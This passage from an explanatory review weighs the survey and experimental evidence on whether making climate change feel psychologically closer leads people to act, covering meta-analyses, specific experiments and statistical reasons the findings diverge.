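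Under the guideline that Spence and colleagues used for their own results, correlations from .10 to .23 are small and those from .24 to .36 are medium, so the pooled figure is on the border between the two. People who see climate change as more distant do tend to do less about it, so critics who call the survey evidence for the distance explanation weak should mean that the link is modest, not absent.

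The true association could be somewhat stronger than −.24, because unreliable questions weaken measured correlations. If the distance and action scales both had a typical reliability of .70, a measured −.24 would correspond to a true correlation of about −.34, or 12 percent of the variation. But −.24 may also overstate the importance of distance itself, because part of the correlation would be due to disbelief in climate change if the distance scales partly measure it.

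Even a correlation of −.34 would not show that distance is the main reason for inaction. The correlation could also arise because acting makes climate change feel closer, or because something else, such as political outlook, influences both perceived distance and action.

### Why only 9 of 26 studies found it

Barely a third of the studies in the 2023 review found the expected result, which seems odd if the average correlation is −.24. The usual explanation would be small samples, which can easily miss a modest association.

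Small samples can't be the full explanation here. A survey of 200 people has about a 93 percent chance of detecting a correlation of −.24 at the usual standard of statistical significance, so about 24 of 26 such surveys should detect it. Two hundred is a realistic size, since two of the Australian surveys by Wang and colleagues had 218 and 216 participants. Small samples alone would bring the number down to 9 only if the typical survey had about 44 participants.

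Heterogeneity explains some of the gap. With the spread of true correlations in the illustration above, 26 surveys of 200 people would give about 19 successes instead of 24. More variation would lower the expected number further, but if the true correlations spread evenly to either side of the average, it would stay above 13 however wide the spread is. This is because a survey of this size needs a correlation of about −.14 to reach significance, and the average is stronger than that, so more than half of the surveys would reach it. Even with extreme variation, 9 successes would still be on the low side.

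The remaining explanation is probably how reviewers score mixed results. Many surveys test several kinds of distance against one or more kinds of action, and a vote count reduces each survey's results to a single verdict. If a reviewer counts a study as a success only when every result is as expected, each extra test is another chance to fail. If a survey of 200 people tests four kinds of distance, each with a true correlation of −.24 with action, the chance that all four tests succeed could be as low as 75 percent. The chance is lower still if one of the four kinds has no real link with action.

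The 2010 British survey, for example, had far more participants than it needed to detect a modest correlation. Yet of its six measures of distance, four predicted less willingness to save energy, one predicted nothing and one predicted slightly more willingness. Under a strict rule, this study would count as mixed rather than as a success. But in a meta-analysis that used its combined scale, the same answers would yield a correlation of roughly −.38, much stronger than the average.

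The two reviews also covered different sets of studies, 26 in one and 40 in the other, so their results did not have to match exactly. But they do not contradict each other. The vote count gives good reason to doubt that every kind of distance is associated with every kind of inaction, and the developing-countries question shows that at least one kind can be associated with slightly more willingness to act. The vote count was a poor guide to whether distance and action are related on average, and the pooled −.24 is better evidence on that.

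## Experiments that bring climate change closer

People who see climate change as more distant tend to do somewhat less about it, but that doesn't show that making it seem closer would lead them to do more. To test this, researchers show some people a version of climate change that looks near, and show others a different version or nothing about the climate. They then compare what the groups think, intend and do.

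### How a successful experiment worked

Jones, Hine and Marks (2017), in *The Future is Now*, reported an early success. Their experiment had three steps:

1. They recruited 333 Australian residents.
2. They assigned each person at random to one of two messages about climate change, one meant to make it feel more distant and the other to make it feel closer.
3. They compared the two groups' answers to questions about climate change.

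In a survey, people who feel close to climate change may also be more environmentally minded or more anxious in general. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, so the groups should be much alike in everything else. If their answers then differ by more than chance would easily produce, the messages are the likely reason.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues report in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024) that the closer message raised concern about climate change and strengthened people's stated intentions to take steps such as using less energy. These results are encouraging, but people may not act on their stated intentions. Someone who has just read about droughts in Australia can say that he will use less electricity and then leave the air conditioning on all evening.

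The comparison also doesn't show which message made the difference. Suppose people who read nothing would rate their intention to save energy at 5 out of 7. If the close group averages 5 and the distant group 4.6, the whole difference comes from the distant message lowering people's intention. A council deciding whether to send out a leaflet about local floods would learn little from this, because it needs to know how the leaflet compares with no leaflet. The result would be more useful to a campaign that already uses a distant message, such as one about polar bears, and could replace it with a close one.

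Bashir and colleagues reported another success in 2014, in an experiment that gave people no news about the climate. As Wang and colleagues describe it, participants marked a future year, such as 2020, on a line that began in 2010. For some, the line ended in 2025, so 2020 was two-thirds of the way along and seemed far off. For others it ended in 2085, which put 2020 near the start. The people with the longer line felt closer to 2020, and this closeness predicted stronger intentions to help the environment and more self-reported behaviour. Fear of floods can't easily explain the result, because the task didn't show any. But Wang and colleagues note that the effects were small and that other experiments on timing have not followed the same pattern.

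### Local droughts and hurricanes

The Australian experiment by Wang and colleagues gave people real money to donate, rather than only asking about their intentions. In 2015, students in Perth watched a video map showing rainfall in their part of Western Australia declining over 70 years. The researchers used the same rainfall data for everyone but changed the dates, so that severe drought arrived in 2014, 2050 or 2085. Half the viewers then answered questions about how rainfall was changing, which should encourage concrete thinking, and the other half answered questions about why, which should encourage abstract thinking. A control group skipped the video and the questions.

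Each student then found ten one-dollar coins in an envelope and could keep them or put some in a locked box for a charity that restores local landscapes. The students also rated their willingness to give up time, money and effort for the environment. As they left, they chose between a Fairtrade chocolate and an ordinary one, and the experimenter discreetly recorded the choice.

Changing the date of the drought had no significant effect on donations, willingness to make sacrifices or choice of chocolate. It also did not change how distant climate change felt. If anything, the students whose video showed the drought as already here were the least willing to make sacrifices. Wang and colleagues suggest that these students may have taken current rainfall as normal and so not seen the end of the video as harmful.

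Although the attempt to change perceived distance failed, the usual survey pattern appeared among the same students. Those who felt closer to climate change gave more money (*r* = −.22 between distance and donations) and were more willing to make sacrifices (*r* = −.36).

Two features of the experiment limit what the null result can show. Everyone who watched the video saw their own region and then read that climate change "is happening now", including the students whose drought was 70 years away, so the three versions may have felt more alike than their dates suggest. The groups were also fairly small, with about 90 students for each date, which makes the experiment better evidence against a large effect than a small one. If moving the drought from 2085 to 2014 had raised donations by 80 cents, or a fifth of a standard deviation, a comparison of those two groups would have detected it only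 about a quarter of the time.

*Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* reports a 2023 experiment in Texas that varied place instead of time. All 472 participants read that climate change was making extreme weather more frequent and severe. One group also read about Hurricane Imelda, which struck Texas in 2019, and another about Cyclone Idai, which struck Africa the same year. A control group got no example. The control group makes it possible to tell whether the local storm helped or the foreign storm hurt, which comparing only a close message with a distant one would not.

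The three groups did not differ in how distant climate change felt, and the storms had no significant effect on perceived risk, support for climate policy or intentions to cut emissions. People who felt closer to climate change still scored higher on all three outcomes, whichever message they had read.

The result for intentions is weak evidence because the questions had a reliability of only .44, so noise could easily have hidden a small effect. The policy questions had a reliability of .85, which makes their null result more informative. The researchers excluded 305 of the 777 people who finished the survey for failing attention checks, so the remaining participants probably took in more of what they read than a newspaper's readers would.

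The researchers had expected Texans' recent experience of hurricanes to strengthen the local message, but they also note that this experience may leave little psychological distance to remove. A woman in Houston who has boarded up her windows twice would learn little from a paragraph about Imelda.

The local message did have an effect in a follow-up with 414 Texans. Reading about a wildfire in the state and the human causes of climate change made people more anxious about the climate than writing about their evening routine did. This does not show that a local story changes what people do.

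### People who respond differently

An average effect could be near zero because people react in opposite ways. If a story about a local flood encourages half its readers and annoys the other half, their reactions may cancel out.

Rickard and colleagues, whose study appears in the review by Maiella and colleagues, gave 376 participants in New York State and Singapore short stories about major climate impacts. The impacts began in 2020, 2047 or 2066, in either New York City or Singapore. The researchers then measured support for climate policy. According to Wang and colleagues, support was highest among conservatives who read about New York in 2066, which is close in place but far off in time. Liberals' answers varied less from story to story. If closeness simply raised support, American readers should have responded most to New York in 2020.

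*Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* describes an experiment with Vermont residents that found a similar split between people with different values. Some read about a flood in Vermont, others read about one in Pakistan, and a third group received no information. People who cared strongly about their own success and enjoyment were less willing to act if they had read about the Vermont flood than if they were in either of the other groups. People who cared strongly about others and nature stated stronger intentions to act whichever message they saw.

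These results suggest that a close threat can make some people defensive, but they are tentative. The Texan researchers looked for the same backlash among people who valued their own success, in a state with more conservatives than Vermont, and did not find it. With three dates, two places and several political groups, one combination could also easily come out highest by chance. The evidence does not yet justify sending conservatives a separate message about 2066.

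### The 63-country tournament

The best case for proximising comes from a much larger experiment. Between July 2022 and July 2023, Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 interventions against each other and a control condition on 59,440 people from 63 countries. The organisers chose the interventions from 36 ideas proposed by researchers around the world. Donald Hine, one of the researchers behind the successful 2017 Australian study, helped design the intervention meant to reduce psychological distance.

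That intervention involved much more than changing a date or naming a storm. Participants first read that humans were the main cause of climate change and that it was already harming people in every region. They then read about two recent disasters in their own part of the world, which for Americans were the 2021 heatwave and hurricanes Harvey and Irma. Next, they ticked the areas of life they thought climate change affected, from food production to mental health, and learned that every box was correct. Finally, they imagined the consequences happening today and wrote a few sentences about what these would mean for themselves, their family and friends, and their community.

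The control group read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs, their support for climate policies and whether they would share a post about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could earn real trees for a reforestation project by doing a dull task.

The distance intervention raised belief in climate change by 2.3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than any other intervention. The likely range was 1.6 to 2.9 points, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance. Average belief was already about 86, so many people's scores had little room to rise. The intervention had the largest effect on people who were unsure, but it also raised belief among those who started below 35.

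This is a success, but the effect may come as much from information as from closeness. One of the four belief questions asked whether human activities cause climate change, and participants in the distance group had just read that there was "no doubt" about it. Some may have learned this and others just repeated it. The experiment did not measure perceived distance as an outcome, so it can't show whether people believed more because climate change felt nearer.

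Reducing psychological distance also raised support for climate policies, such as carbon taxes and better public transport, among people with moderate to high initial belief, but it had little effect on sceptics. It also made participants more willing to share the post, though most of the interventions did this.

The largest gain in policy support, 2.6 points, came from a different intervention, in which people wrote a letter for a child to read in 2055. Vlasceanu and colleagues cite earlier work in which such letters reduced the distance between people's present choices and future generations, so the result could further support proximising. But the letter writers also described what they had done for the planet and how they wanted future generations to remember them, so pride or a wish to look consistent could also have raised their support.

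The behavioural measure was a task in which participants earned trees by searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each completed page paid for one tree, up to eight, and participants could stop at any time. None of the 11 interventions increased the number of trees, and the distance intervention appeared to reduce it.

Fatigue or impatience may explain part of the drop. The interventions that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, and someone who has set aside 15 minutes for a survey has less time left for the tree-planting task after writing about her family and the climate. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five interventions appeared to increase tree planting, but the distance intervention was not one of them. The adjustment is only a rough guide, because people who spend longer on a survey may differ from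 those who rush.

The limit of eight trees also made a gain hard to detect. About 53 percent of the control group completed all eight pages, and an intervention could lead people like them to plant fewer trees but not more. Vlasceanu and colleagues raise another possibility, that vivid disasters make planting a tree seem pointless. They did not test this, but if it is right, a message can make climate change feel close while making the offered action feel too small.

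### Physical effort after the same kind of message

A later experiment had a more favourable result for behaviour. The preprint *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* reports on 3,055 people in Bulgaria, Greece, Nigeria, Sweden, Britain and the United States. They too received one of 11 interventions proposed by experts, or none. They then chose repeatedly whether to exert between 50 and 95 percent of their maximum physical effort to reduce carbon emissions.

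Only two interventions had consistent positive effects on these choices. One reduced psychological distance, and the other presented climate action as patriotic and as a way to protect the national way of life. The researchers also measured how hard people would work for a similar non-environmental cause, which helps separate motivation to help the climate from a general willingness to work hard.

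The result is the strongest evidence so far that reducing distance can affect more than what people say. It is also more consistent with the tournament than it first appears. The tree task mainly required time, and people had already spent time on a long intervention, whereas the effort task mainly required exertion. After reading a message, people might be more willing to exert themselves but still have too little time to search through numbers.

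There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Each of the 12 conditions had only about 255 people on average, compared with nearly 5,000 per condition in the tournament. Testing 11 interventions also raises the odds that at least one will appear to work by chance, although the consistency across several analyses makes pure luck less likely. And making a few bursts of effort during a study is much easier than giving up a car.

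The patriotic message also succeeded, which makes the results harder to interpret. The tournament's version described floods and fires in the participant's own country before appealing to national pride. If the later study used the same text, both successful interventions described local impacts. Those descriptions could have caused the effects on their own, or they could work best with something else, such as a reason to identify with the people in danger. The experiment did not separate these possibilities.

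### A suburb in a subject line

Making climate change feel closer might work better when the outcome is adaptation. In *Enhancing climate resilience with proximal cues in personalized climate disaster preparedness messaging*, Nobel and Hiscox (2025) tested this outside a survey. Working with an Australian bank, they emailed 12,985 customers who owned homes in fire-prone parts of New South Wales about preparing for bushfires. The emails went out from 12 December 2023, at the start of the Australian summer.

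Half the customers got an email with a subject line and header about keeping "your property" safe. For the others, the subject line and header also named their suburb. The rest of the email was the same for everyone: clear the gutters, maintain the lawn, remove anything that could feed a fire, and click for more information.

Naming the suburb doubled the share of people who clicked, from 0.48 to 0.96 percent. That is 62 people instead of 31, or about one extra click for every 200 emails. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the change cost almost nothing, so a bank has little reason not to make it.

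Before the experiment, Nobel and Hiscox named visits to the information page as a primary outcome, but they switched to clicks because the bank's system did not record every visit. Recorded visits also rose, from 4 to 19, so changing the main outcome after seeing the data did not turn a failure into a success. The relative increase was larger for visits than for clicks, but it is based on very few people. The share of people who opened the email rose only from 53.2 to 54.9 percent, which was not statistically significant.

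The experiment's implications for psychological distance are less clear. Nobel and Hiscox did not ask anyone how distant fires or climate change felt. Both emails concerned the reader's own house in the coming summer, and both named the suburb in the body text. A customer in Katoomba who opened the generic version would still have read that her property in Katoomba might be at risk. The name in the header may have made fires feel closer, but it may also just have caught customers' attention or made the email look less like advertising. Clicking also does not show that a customer went on to clear the gutters, a limitation Nobel and Hiscox acknowledge when they call engagement a proxy for action.

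Nobel and Hiscox use their result to defend proximising against the recent criticism with three main arguments. First, in the 63-country tournament, the distance intervention ranked highest for belief and the letter to a future child ranked highest for policy support. Second, small effects can matter when a message is cheap and reaches many people. Third, earlier critics had argued that proximising works only if the place means something to the reader and the reader feels able to respond to the threat, and Nobel and Hiscox say their email met both conditions.

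The argument about effort is sound, at least for clicks. The tournament supports proximising as a way to change beliefs and opinions, but citing it as evidence about climate action in general leaves out the tree-planting result. The argument about conditions is plausible, but the email experiment didn't test it, because both groups got an email about their own home with the same practical steps. A test would have needed to send some people a local warning without the steps, or one that named a place that meant nothing to them.

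### What the experiments add up to

The main experiments disagree even when they measure the same kind of outcome.

| Outcome | Rose after the closer message | Did not rise |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, concern or perceived risk | Jones and colleagues; Vlasceanu and colleagues | *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* |
| Stated intentions | Jones and colleagues; Vlasceanu and colleagues (sharing a post) | Wang and colleagues; *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* |
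| Policy support | Vlasceanu and colleagues | *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* |
| Behaviour | *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (physical effort); Nobel and Hiscox (clicks) | Wang and colleagues (donations, chocolate); Vlasceanu and colleagues (trees) |

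In the 2023 vote count by van Valkengoed and colleagues, 25 of 30 studies did not show that reducing psychological distance increased engagement. The other five give a rough idea of how large the typical effect could be.

If each of the 30 studies had compared two groups of 150 people, and reducing distance raised action by 0.2 standard deviations, about 12 studies should have succeeded. With an effect of only 0.06 standard deviations, about two should have. The actual count was five, which is closer to the second figure. The calculation is crude, since the studies varied in size and many had several outcomes, but it suggests that the vote count reflects a small average effect more than bad luck.

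The meta-analysis by Langlais and colleagues estimates an average effect of *r* = .03 for experiments, based on 84 effect sizes from 34 studies with 57,855 participants in total. They call this effect negligible, and tests for publication bias did not change the conclusion. If 100 people got a message that brings climate change closer and 100 didn't, about 51 of the first group would do more than the typical person, compared with about 49 of the second.

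A correlation can look tiny for a rare behaviour even when the relative change is large. In the bushfire emails, clicks doubled with the suburb header, but the correlation between getting the header and clicking was also about .03 because hardly anyone clicked in either group. Meta-analysts often convert the odds of clicking instead, which would give an *r* of about .19. So a message with an *r* of .03 may still be worth sending, but an average *r* of .03 does rule out a large change in action from the average attempt to bring climate change closer.

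The effects also showed moderate to high heterogeneity. Experiments that changed several dimensions of distance at once had larger effects than those that changed only one. Some of the individual results fit this pattern. The Perth video changed only the date and the Texan messages only the place, whereas the tournament's intervention combined present, local and personal consequences with a statement that the science was beyond doubt. But messages that change several dimensions also tend to be longer and contain more information, so the number of dimensions may not be why their effects are larger.

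Langlais and colleagues estimate that experiments could achieve an *r* above .10 for personal intentions under the most favourable conditions. At .10, about 54 of 100 people who got the message would have stronger intentions than the typical person, compared with 46 of 100 who didn't. That would be a useful effect for a cheap message. However, the estimate is probably somewhat too high because it comes from exploratory analyses, and it doesn't measure how many people would act on their intentions.

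It is unclear whether the tournament is one of the 34 studies. It had more participants than the whole experimental meta-analysis, so Langlais and colleagues can't have included all of it. They could have included just the distance and control groups, which would come to about 9,900 people if all 12 groups were the same size. If they did, the tournament and the pooled average share some evidence and are not independent findings. If they did not, adding the tournament would probably not change the average much, because its effects on policy support and sharing were small and its effect on tree planting was apparently negative.

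Langlais and colleagues still recommend that communicators try to reduce psychological distance, but with better methods and alongside strategies that target behaviour directly and help people act on their intentions. For example, a council could send residents a map of local flood risk along with an appointment to have flood barriers fitted. To learn whether the map helped, it would also have to offer some residents the appointment without the map, because the appointment alone might be enough.

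## Why surveys and experiments give different answers

In surveys, people who see climate change as more distant tend to do less about it (a pooled *r* of −.24), yet in experiments, messages meant to make it seem closer barely raise action (.03). This could mean either that distance doesn't cause inaction and the surveys were misleading, or that distance does hold people back but the messages hardly changed how distant climate change seemed.

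Research on hope has a similar gap. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023), a meta-analysis of 46 studies, found that more hopeful people were somewhat more engaged with climate change (*r* = .18). Attempts to make people hopeful had an average effect on engagement of only *d* = .08 (*r* of about .04). So the gap may have as much to do with surveys and short experiments in general as with distance.

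### Something else may cause both

Two things can be correlated because a third thing causes both, which statisticians call confounding. Suppose conservatism has a correlation of .5 with seeing climate change as distant and −.5 with acting on it. If nothing else connects distance with action, their correlation will be .5 × −.5 = −.25. That is slightly stronger than the pooled survey result, even though distance has no effect on action in this example.

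Many factors besides politics could explain the link found in surveys. Keller and colleagues found in their 2022 review that people who feel close to climate change also tend to have a green self-image, a commitment to conservation and a belief that nature is fragile. People usually develop such values over years, so the values may well have come before the feeling of closeness. Wealth is another possibility. Keller (2023), in *Helpful Abstraction, Barrier to Urgency, or Both?*, notes that the top tenth of earners in Britain use about three times as much energy as people in the bottom third, partly through flights and car journeys. A rich household may feel safe from floods and also fly a lot, even if it doesn't fly because it feels safe.

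Researchers can partly deal with this by comparing people who have the same politics or income. Concern is harder to handle. In the 2010 British survey, the link between distance and willingness to save energy shrank by about three-quarters once the analysis included concern. Two explanations fit this result equally well. Concern may lead people both to see climate change as near and to save energy, in which case the adjustment removed a misleading correlation. Or feeling close to climate change may make people concerned, and that concern may make them save energy, in which case the adjustment removed most of the effect the researchers were looking for.

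Random assignment protects experiments from confounding, so confounding in the surveys could in principle explain the whole gap between survey and experimental results. The surveys don't show how much of the gap it actually explains.

### When concern or action comes first

Worry could also make climate change feel close, rather than the other way round. A woman who is already worried about climate change may read more about it and notice every flood in the local paper, and after a few years it feels close. Getting her neighbour to see it as close would not necessarily make him worry or act.

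The best evidence on this concerns belief in climate change, which overlaps with hypothetical distance. In a thesis at the University of Waikato, Mala used two yearly rounds of a national survey of 13,918 New Zealanders. Two rounds can show whether belief predicts action a year later among people who started out equally active, and whether action likewise predicts later belief. Mala found partial support for both. If distance behaves like belief, some of the correlation between distance and action in surveys comes from action changing how people see the problem.

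Two survey rounds are not enough to be confident about this. Some people are permanently more convinced and more active than others, and over two rounds these lasting differences can look like conviction leading to action, or the reverse.

### Questions that measure more than distance

Distance scales can partly measure disbelief. The British scale, for example, included the statement "I am uncertain that climate change is really happening". Keller and colleagues point out that a person with such doubts will score high on both scepticism and hypothetical distance. To the extent that the scales measure disbelief, the correlation shows only that people who don't think there is a problem are less likely to act on it.

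In one study in their review, Verplanken and colleagues gave 306 Americans and Europeans 16 questions based on the British ones and checked which answers went together. The answers formed three groups: consequences nearby, consequences far away, and scepticism. These groups did not match the four dimensions of distance.

Other survey questions meant to measure psychological distance also partly measure perceived risk. Steynor and colleagues measured social distance among 40 policy influencers in southern Africa by asking how much of a threat climate change was to them personally. A person could answer "not much" because she expects the harm to fall on others, or because she expects little harm to anyone.

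Wang and colleagues' comparison of two scales may reflect the same problem. The agree-or-disagree scale, which included items about doubt, explained more than the sliders that asked people to place climate impacts in time and space. But the agree-or-disagree scale was also more reliable, which would strengthen its correlations even without overlap.

Overlap with disbelief can't fully explain the survey results. In the British survey, people who expected climate change to affect their local area or people like themselves, or to affect Britain soon, were more willing to save energy, even when the analysis controlled for doubt about climate change.

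Another weakness of surveys is that the same person usually reports both the distance and the action. Someone who wants to look responsible may say climate change is close and also exaggerate how often she takes the bus. This probably inflates some of the correlations, but it doesn't explain the Perth result well, because the students who felt closer to climate change gave away more real money.

### Messages that barely move distance

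Researchers use a manipulation check to find out whether a message changed how distant climate change feels, usually by asking both groups about distance afterwards.

The most common method in the 2022 review was to describe climate impacts as near or far. Keller and colleagues found 23 experiments of this type that checked afterwards whether the groups differed in psychological distance or abstractness of thinking. Thirteen changed every dimension they targeted, seven changed some, and three changed none. Many other experiments in the review had no such check, which makes their null results hard to interpret.

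An experiment can pass its manipulation check even when its message barely changes perceived distance. Chu and Yang's experiment with 1,282 Americans counts as passing, although the message explained only 0.4 percent of the variation in how far away people felt the problem was (*r* of about .06). At the other end of the range, Loy and Spence's message changed spatial distance by 0.87 standard deviations among 508 British residents (*r* of about .40), and social distance by about half as much.

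The checks also measured different things. Some asked how distant climate change felt in general, while others asked only about the date or scenario in the message. A reader can say that a flood in 2066 feels farther off than one in 2020 without changing her mind about climate change.

More recent experiments confirm that perceived distance is hard to change. Seger, Burkardt and colleagues (2026), in *Whose house is on fire; when will we fail?*, tried to make climate change feel closer in time and socially, but the effects on perceived distance were inconsistent.

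Langlais and colleagues had more success in 2024, with 349 French students. Some students read about immediate consequences of climate change and others about distant ones. The researchers also asked some students in each group to relate what they had read to their own experience. Reading about immediate consequences made climate change feel closer only to students who had done this. Combining the two also increased perceived risk, emotional response and engagement in mitigation, and the researchers linked these increases to the change in distance.

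This is good evidence that an ordinary "here and now" message can fail at the first step. The evidence that closeness then raised engagement is weaker. The researchers could randomly assign the messages but not how close each student felt afterwards. Students who felt closest may have cared more to begin with, so the link between closeness and engagement has the same problem as a survey correlation. *How Affinity With Places Affects the Indirect Experience of Climate Extreme Weather* (Keller, Marsh and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of similar analyses in earlier experiments. Relating a heatwave to one's own life could also raise engagement in other ways, for example by bringing back an unpleasant memory.

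### How small an effect to expect

Even if psychological distance did cause inaction, a message that changed it only slightly would have a very small effect on action. The size of this effect is easy to calculate with some simplifying assumptions.

Suppose the whole survey correlation is causal. A person who feels one standard deviation closer to climate change then does 0.24 standard deviations more about it. Now suppose a message shifts perceived distance by an *r* of .125, which means that the people who read it feel about a quarter of a standard deviation closer than those who don't. They should do about 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06 standard deviations more. Converted back into a correlation, that is .125 × .24 = .03, the same as the pooled experimental result. (The minus signs cancel, because the message lowers distance and distance lowers action.)

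The calculation also assumes that the effect is linear, so a quarter of the shift has a quarter of the effect wherever a person starts. It assumes full mediation, meaning that the message affects action only by changing distance. Finally, it assumes that "distance" and "action" mean the same thing in the surveys and the experiments.

These assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly. In an experiment by Brügger that Keller and colleagues describe, information about close impacts made people more willing to act because they saw more risk, but also less willing because they disliked the information. An average near zero can therefore hide a real effect of distance if the message puts people off in some other way. Full mediation can also fail in the other direction, since a message that teaches people something new might raise action without making anything feel closer.

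The .125 is not a measured average. It is the shift that would make the two pooled results agree if the survey correlation were entirely causal, and other combinations would fit as well:

| Shift in perceived distance (*r*) | Effect on action if the whole survey correlation is causal | Effect on action if half of it is causal |
|---|---|---|
| .06 | .014 | .007 |
| .125 | .030 | .015 |
| .25 | .060 | .030 |
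| .40 | .096 | .048 |

An effect of .03 could come from a small shift in a fairly important cause, or from a shift twice as large in a cause half as important. It could also come from the information in the message alone, with distance playing no part.

Many of the shifts that Keller and colleagues tabulate are larger than .125, often between about .15 and .30. If the typical message really shifted distance by .20 and the survey correlation were fully causal, the effect would be about .05, somewhat more than the experiments found. This is only a weak reason to suspect that part of the correlation isn't causal, because experiments that reported a shift may have had better messages than those that didn't, and checks about a specific date can exaggerate how much closer climate change itself felt.

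The near-zero average is therefore stronger evidence against proximising as people have practised it than against distance as a cause. Single experiments are even weaker evidence about the cause. An experiment with two equal groups would need about 8,700 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of .03. Soliman and colleagues studied 147 Canadian students, using a timeline that made a future year feel about a third of a standard deviation closer. Maiella and colleagues report that neither the timeline nor a message about social norms increased action on its own, but the two together raised both intentions and the sustainable behaviour that students reported over the following weeks. If the survey correlation were fully causal, the timeline alone should have had an effect of about .04, which a study of that size would have only about an 8 percent chance of detecting. The combined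 effect is more interesting, but it also needs to be replicated with more people.

Loy and Spence's experiment was a better test because it changed distance so much. But even if the correlation were entirely causal, the experiment, with 508 participants, had at best a slightly better than even chance of detecting an effect on action. In the 2022 review's table, the experiment's message was significantly linked to how relevant climate change seemed, but not to intentions or to how people allocated a budget.

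### People who already feel close

Messages may fail to reduce psychological distance because many people already feel little of it. Polls often find that most people say climate change is already happening where they live. Suppose six in ten residents of a town give climate change the lowest possible distance score, 1 out of 7, and the rest average 4. A leaflet that lowers the others' scores by half a point has a decent effect on them, but it lowers the town's average by only 0.2. A survey would still show any difference in action between the two groups, while an experiment would average the leaflet's effect over all residents.

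If this were the main explanation, messages should work better on people who start out feeling distant. The 63-country tournament partly supports this, since its distance intervention raised belief most among people who were unsure. But it raised policy support mainly among people who already believed in climate change, and had little effect on sceptics. People who start out distant can change more, but they may also be harder to persuade.

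Studies that considered how distant climate change already seemed to people had conflicting results. Brügger and Pidgeon gave 32 Swiss residents a local or a global text, then interviewed them, and found that the residents adjusted what they read to fit their existing beliefs. Fesenfeld and Rinscheid studied more than 9,000 Germans and Americans and found that prior distance was unrelated to their manipulation.

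The ceiling should also have lowered as climate impacts grew more obvious, so effects should be smaller in recent experiments and in badly affected countries. Yet Langlais and colleagues found in their 2026 meta-analyses that neither the year of data collection nor a country's vulnerability explained the differences between studies. The test of vulnerability may not have been very sensitive. In the 2022 review, 45 of the 51 experiments took place in Western countries, where people are less exposed than in much of the world.

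A ceiling effect may well explain why telling people that climate change is happening now does so little. It is a weaker explanation for the failure of messages about who will be harmed. In the pooled self-other studies, 65 percent of participants rated their own risk below other people's, so there was still plenty of room to reduce social distance.

### One message and years of habit

Surveys and experiments may not be studying the same kind of distance. Keller and colleagues note that surveys treat it as a fairly stable belief, while experiments treat it as a temporary state that a researcher can change in one session. In their meta-analyses, Langlais and colleagues favour the view that it is a fairly stable belief. A lasting belief could matter a great deal even if a brief impression doesn't, because people have had time to act on it. A woman who has believed for ten years that floods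 threaten her street has had time to join a campaign and insulate her house, while someone who has just read an article about floods has not.

In an experiment with 972 British residents, reading a single article had little effect. Keller and colleagues published it as a registered report, for which a journal accepts the research plan before the data come in, making a null result harder to hide. They studied "place affinity", which combines how familiar and similar a place seems with how much a person cares about it. Participants read a news article about a flood in Germany, the same article set in Madagascar, or a general article on climate change and flooding.

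People who read about the German flood reported stronger emotions than those who read the general article, and they used more emotional language when summarising what they had read. Compared with people who read about the Madagascar flood, they differed only in the emotional language they used. Perceived risk, support for climate policy and pro-climate behaviour did not differ between the groups.

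The result is useful for editors who wonder whether the location of a disaster will change what readers do, but less useful for testing distance as a cause, since both floods were abroad. In a pilot study, British residents had put only the UK in the highest group for affinity, with Germany in the next. A second pilot found that the differences between groups of countries shrank after people read about extreme weather there, so a vivid report from Madagascar may make the place feel closer. If the groups were equal in size, the experiment would usually have missed effects smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

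Some readers also described distancing themselves from the article, while others started thinking about what they could do. Keller and colleagues could not test whether these reactions affected the outcomes, but the reactions may be one reason stronger feelings did not lead to more action.

People's failure to act on their intentions explains less of the gap between surveys and experiments than it first seems to, because many surveys also measure intentions or self-reported behaviour. It would explain the gap only if experiments used more demanding outcomes than surveys did. Some did, such as the tournament's tree-planting task, but many asked only about intentions or policy support.

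The personal sacrifice an action requires may matter more. Fesenfeld and Rinscheid found that people who saw climate change as close in time were more supportive of climate policy in general, but not of policies against meat and petrol cars that would demand sacrifices from them. *Distance to climate change consequences reduces willingness to engage in low-cost mitigation* reports an effect on actions that require little sacrifice, based on an online experiment in Germany. If closeness mostly affects such actions, both surveys and experiments will give stronger results for them than for harder ones.

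### Studies that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would start with a message that has been shown to change how distant climate change feels overall, such as the personal-experience task from 2024. It would include a control group that gets the same facts without the attempt to make climate change feel closer, so that new information could not explain the result. If the message shifted distance by .40 and the survey correlation were fully causal, the experiment would need about 850 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect on action.

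Testing several messages of different strengths would be better still. If distance is a cause, the messages that reduce it most should usually raise action most. Messages that targeted several dimensions of distance at once had larger effects, which fits this prediction, though their length or content could also explain the difference. If a message made thousands of people feel that climate change was much closer, but they did no more about it, that would be serious evidence against the causal claim.

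Panel data, in which researchers question the same people repeatedly, could test the effects of lasting beliefs that a short message can't change. With at least three rounds, researchers can separate a person's usual level of distance from temporary changes in it. They could then check whether someone who feels closer to climate change than usual later does more than usual, and whether doing more makes it feel closer later. Comparing each person with herself would keep stable values and political views from distorting the result. A local flood still might distort it, by making climate change feel closer and also giving people a practical reason to act.

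Living through a disaster changes psychological distance much more than reading an article does. Miller and Rice (2025), in *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, interviewed 66 people hiking the Pacific Crest Trail during the 2022 wildfire season, some of whom had walked through smoke or had to leave the trail. The hikers' comments gave initial support to the idea that the fires made climate change feel closer and that this closeness went with greener behaviour. But the interviewers asked directly how the fires had changed the hikers' views, and the study did not test these links statistically. A stronger study would question hikers before the season and months after it, and compare those who encountered a fire with those who happened to miss one.

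## How distance compares with other influences on climate action

Whether −.24 is a weak correlation depends on how well other things predict climate action. Researchers have pooled surveys on several of them, including anxiety, hope, identity and people's belief that they can make a difference. They have also pooled experiments on other kinds of climate message, so we can check whether messages about distance do unusually badly.

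### What else predicts climate action

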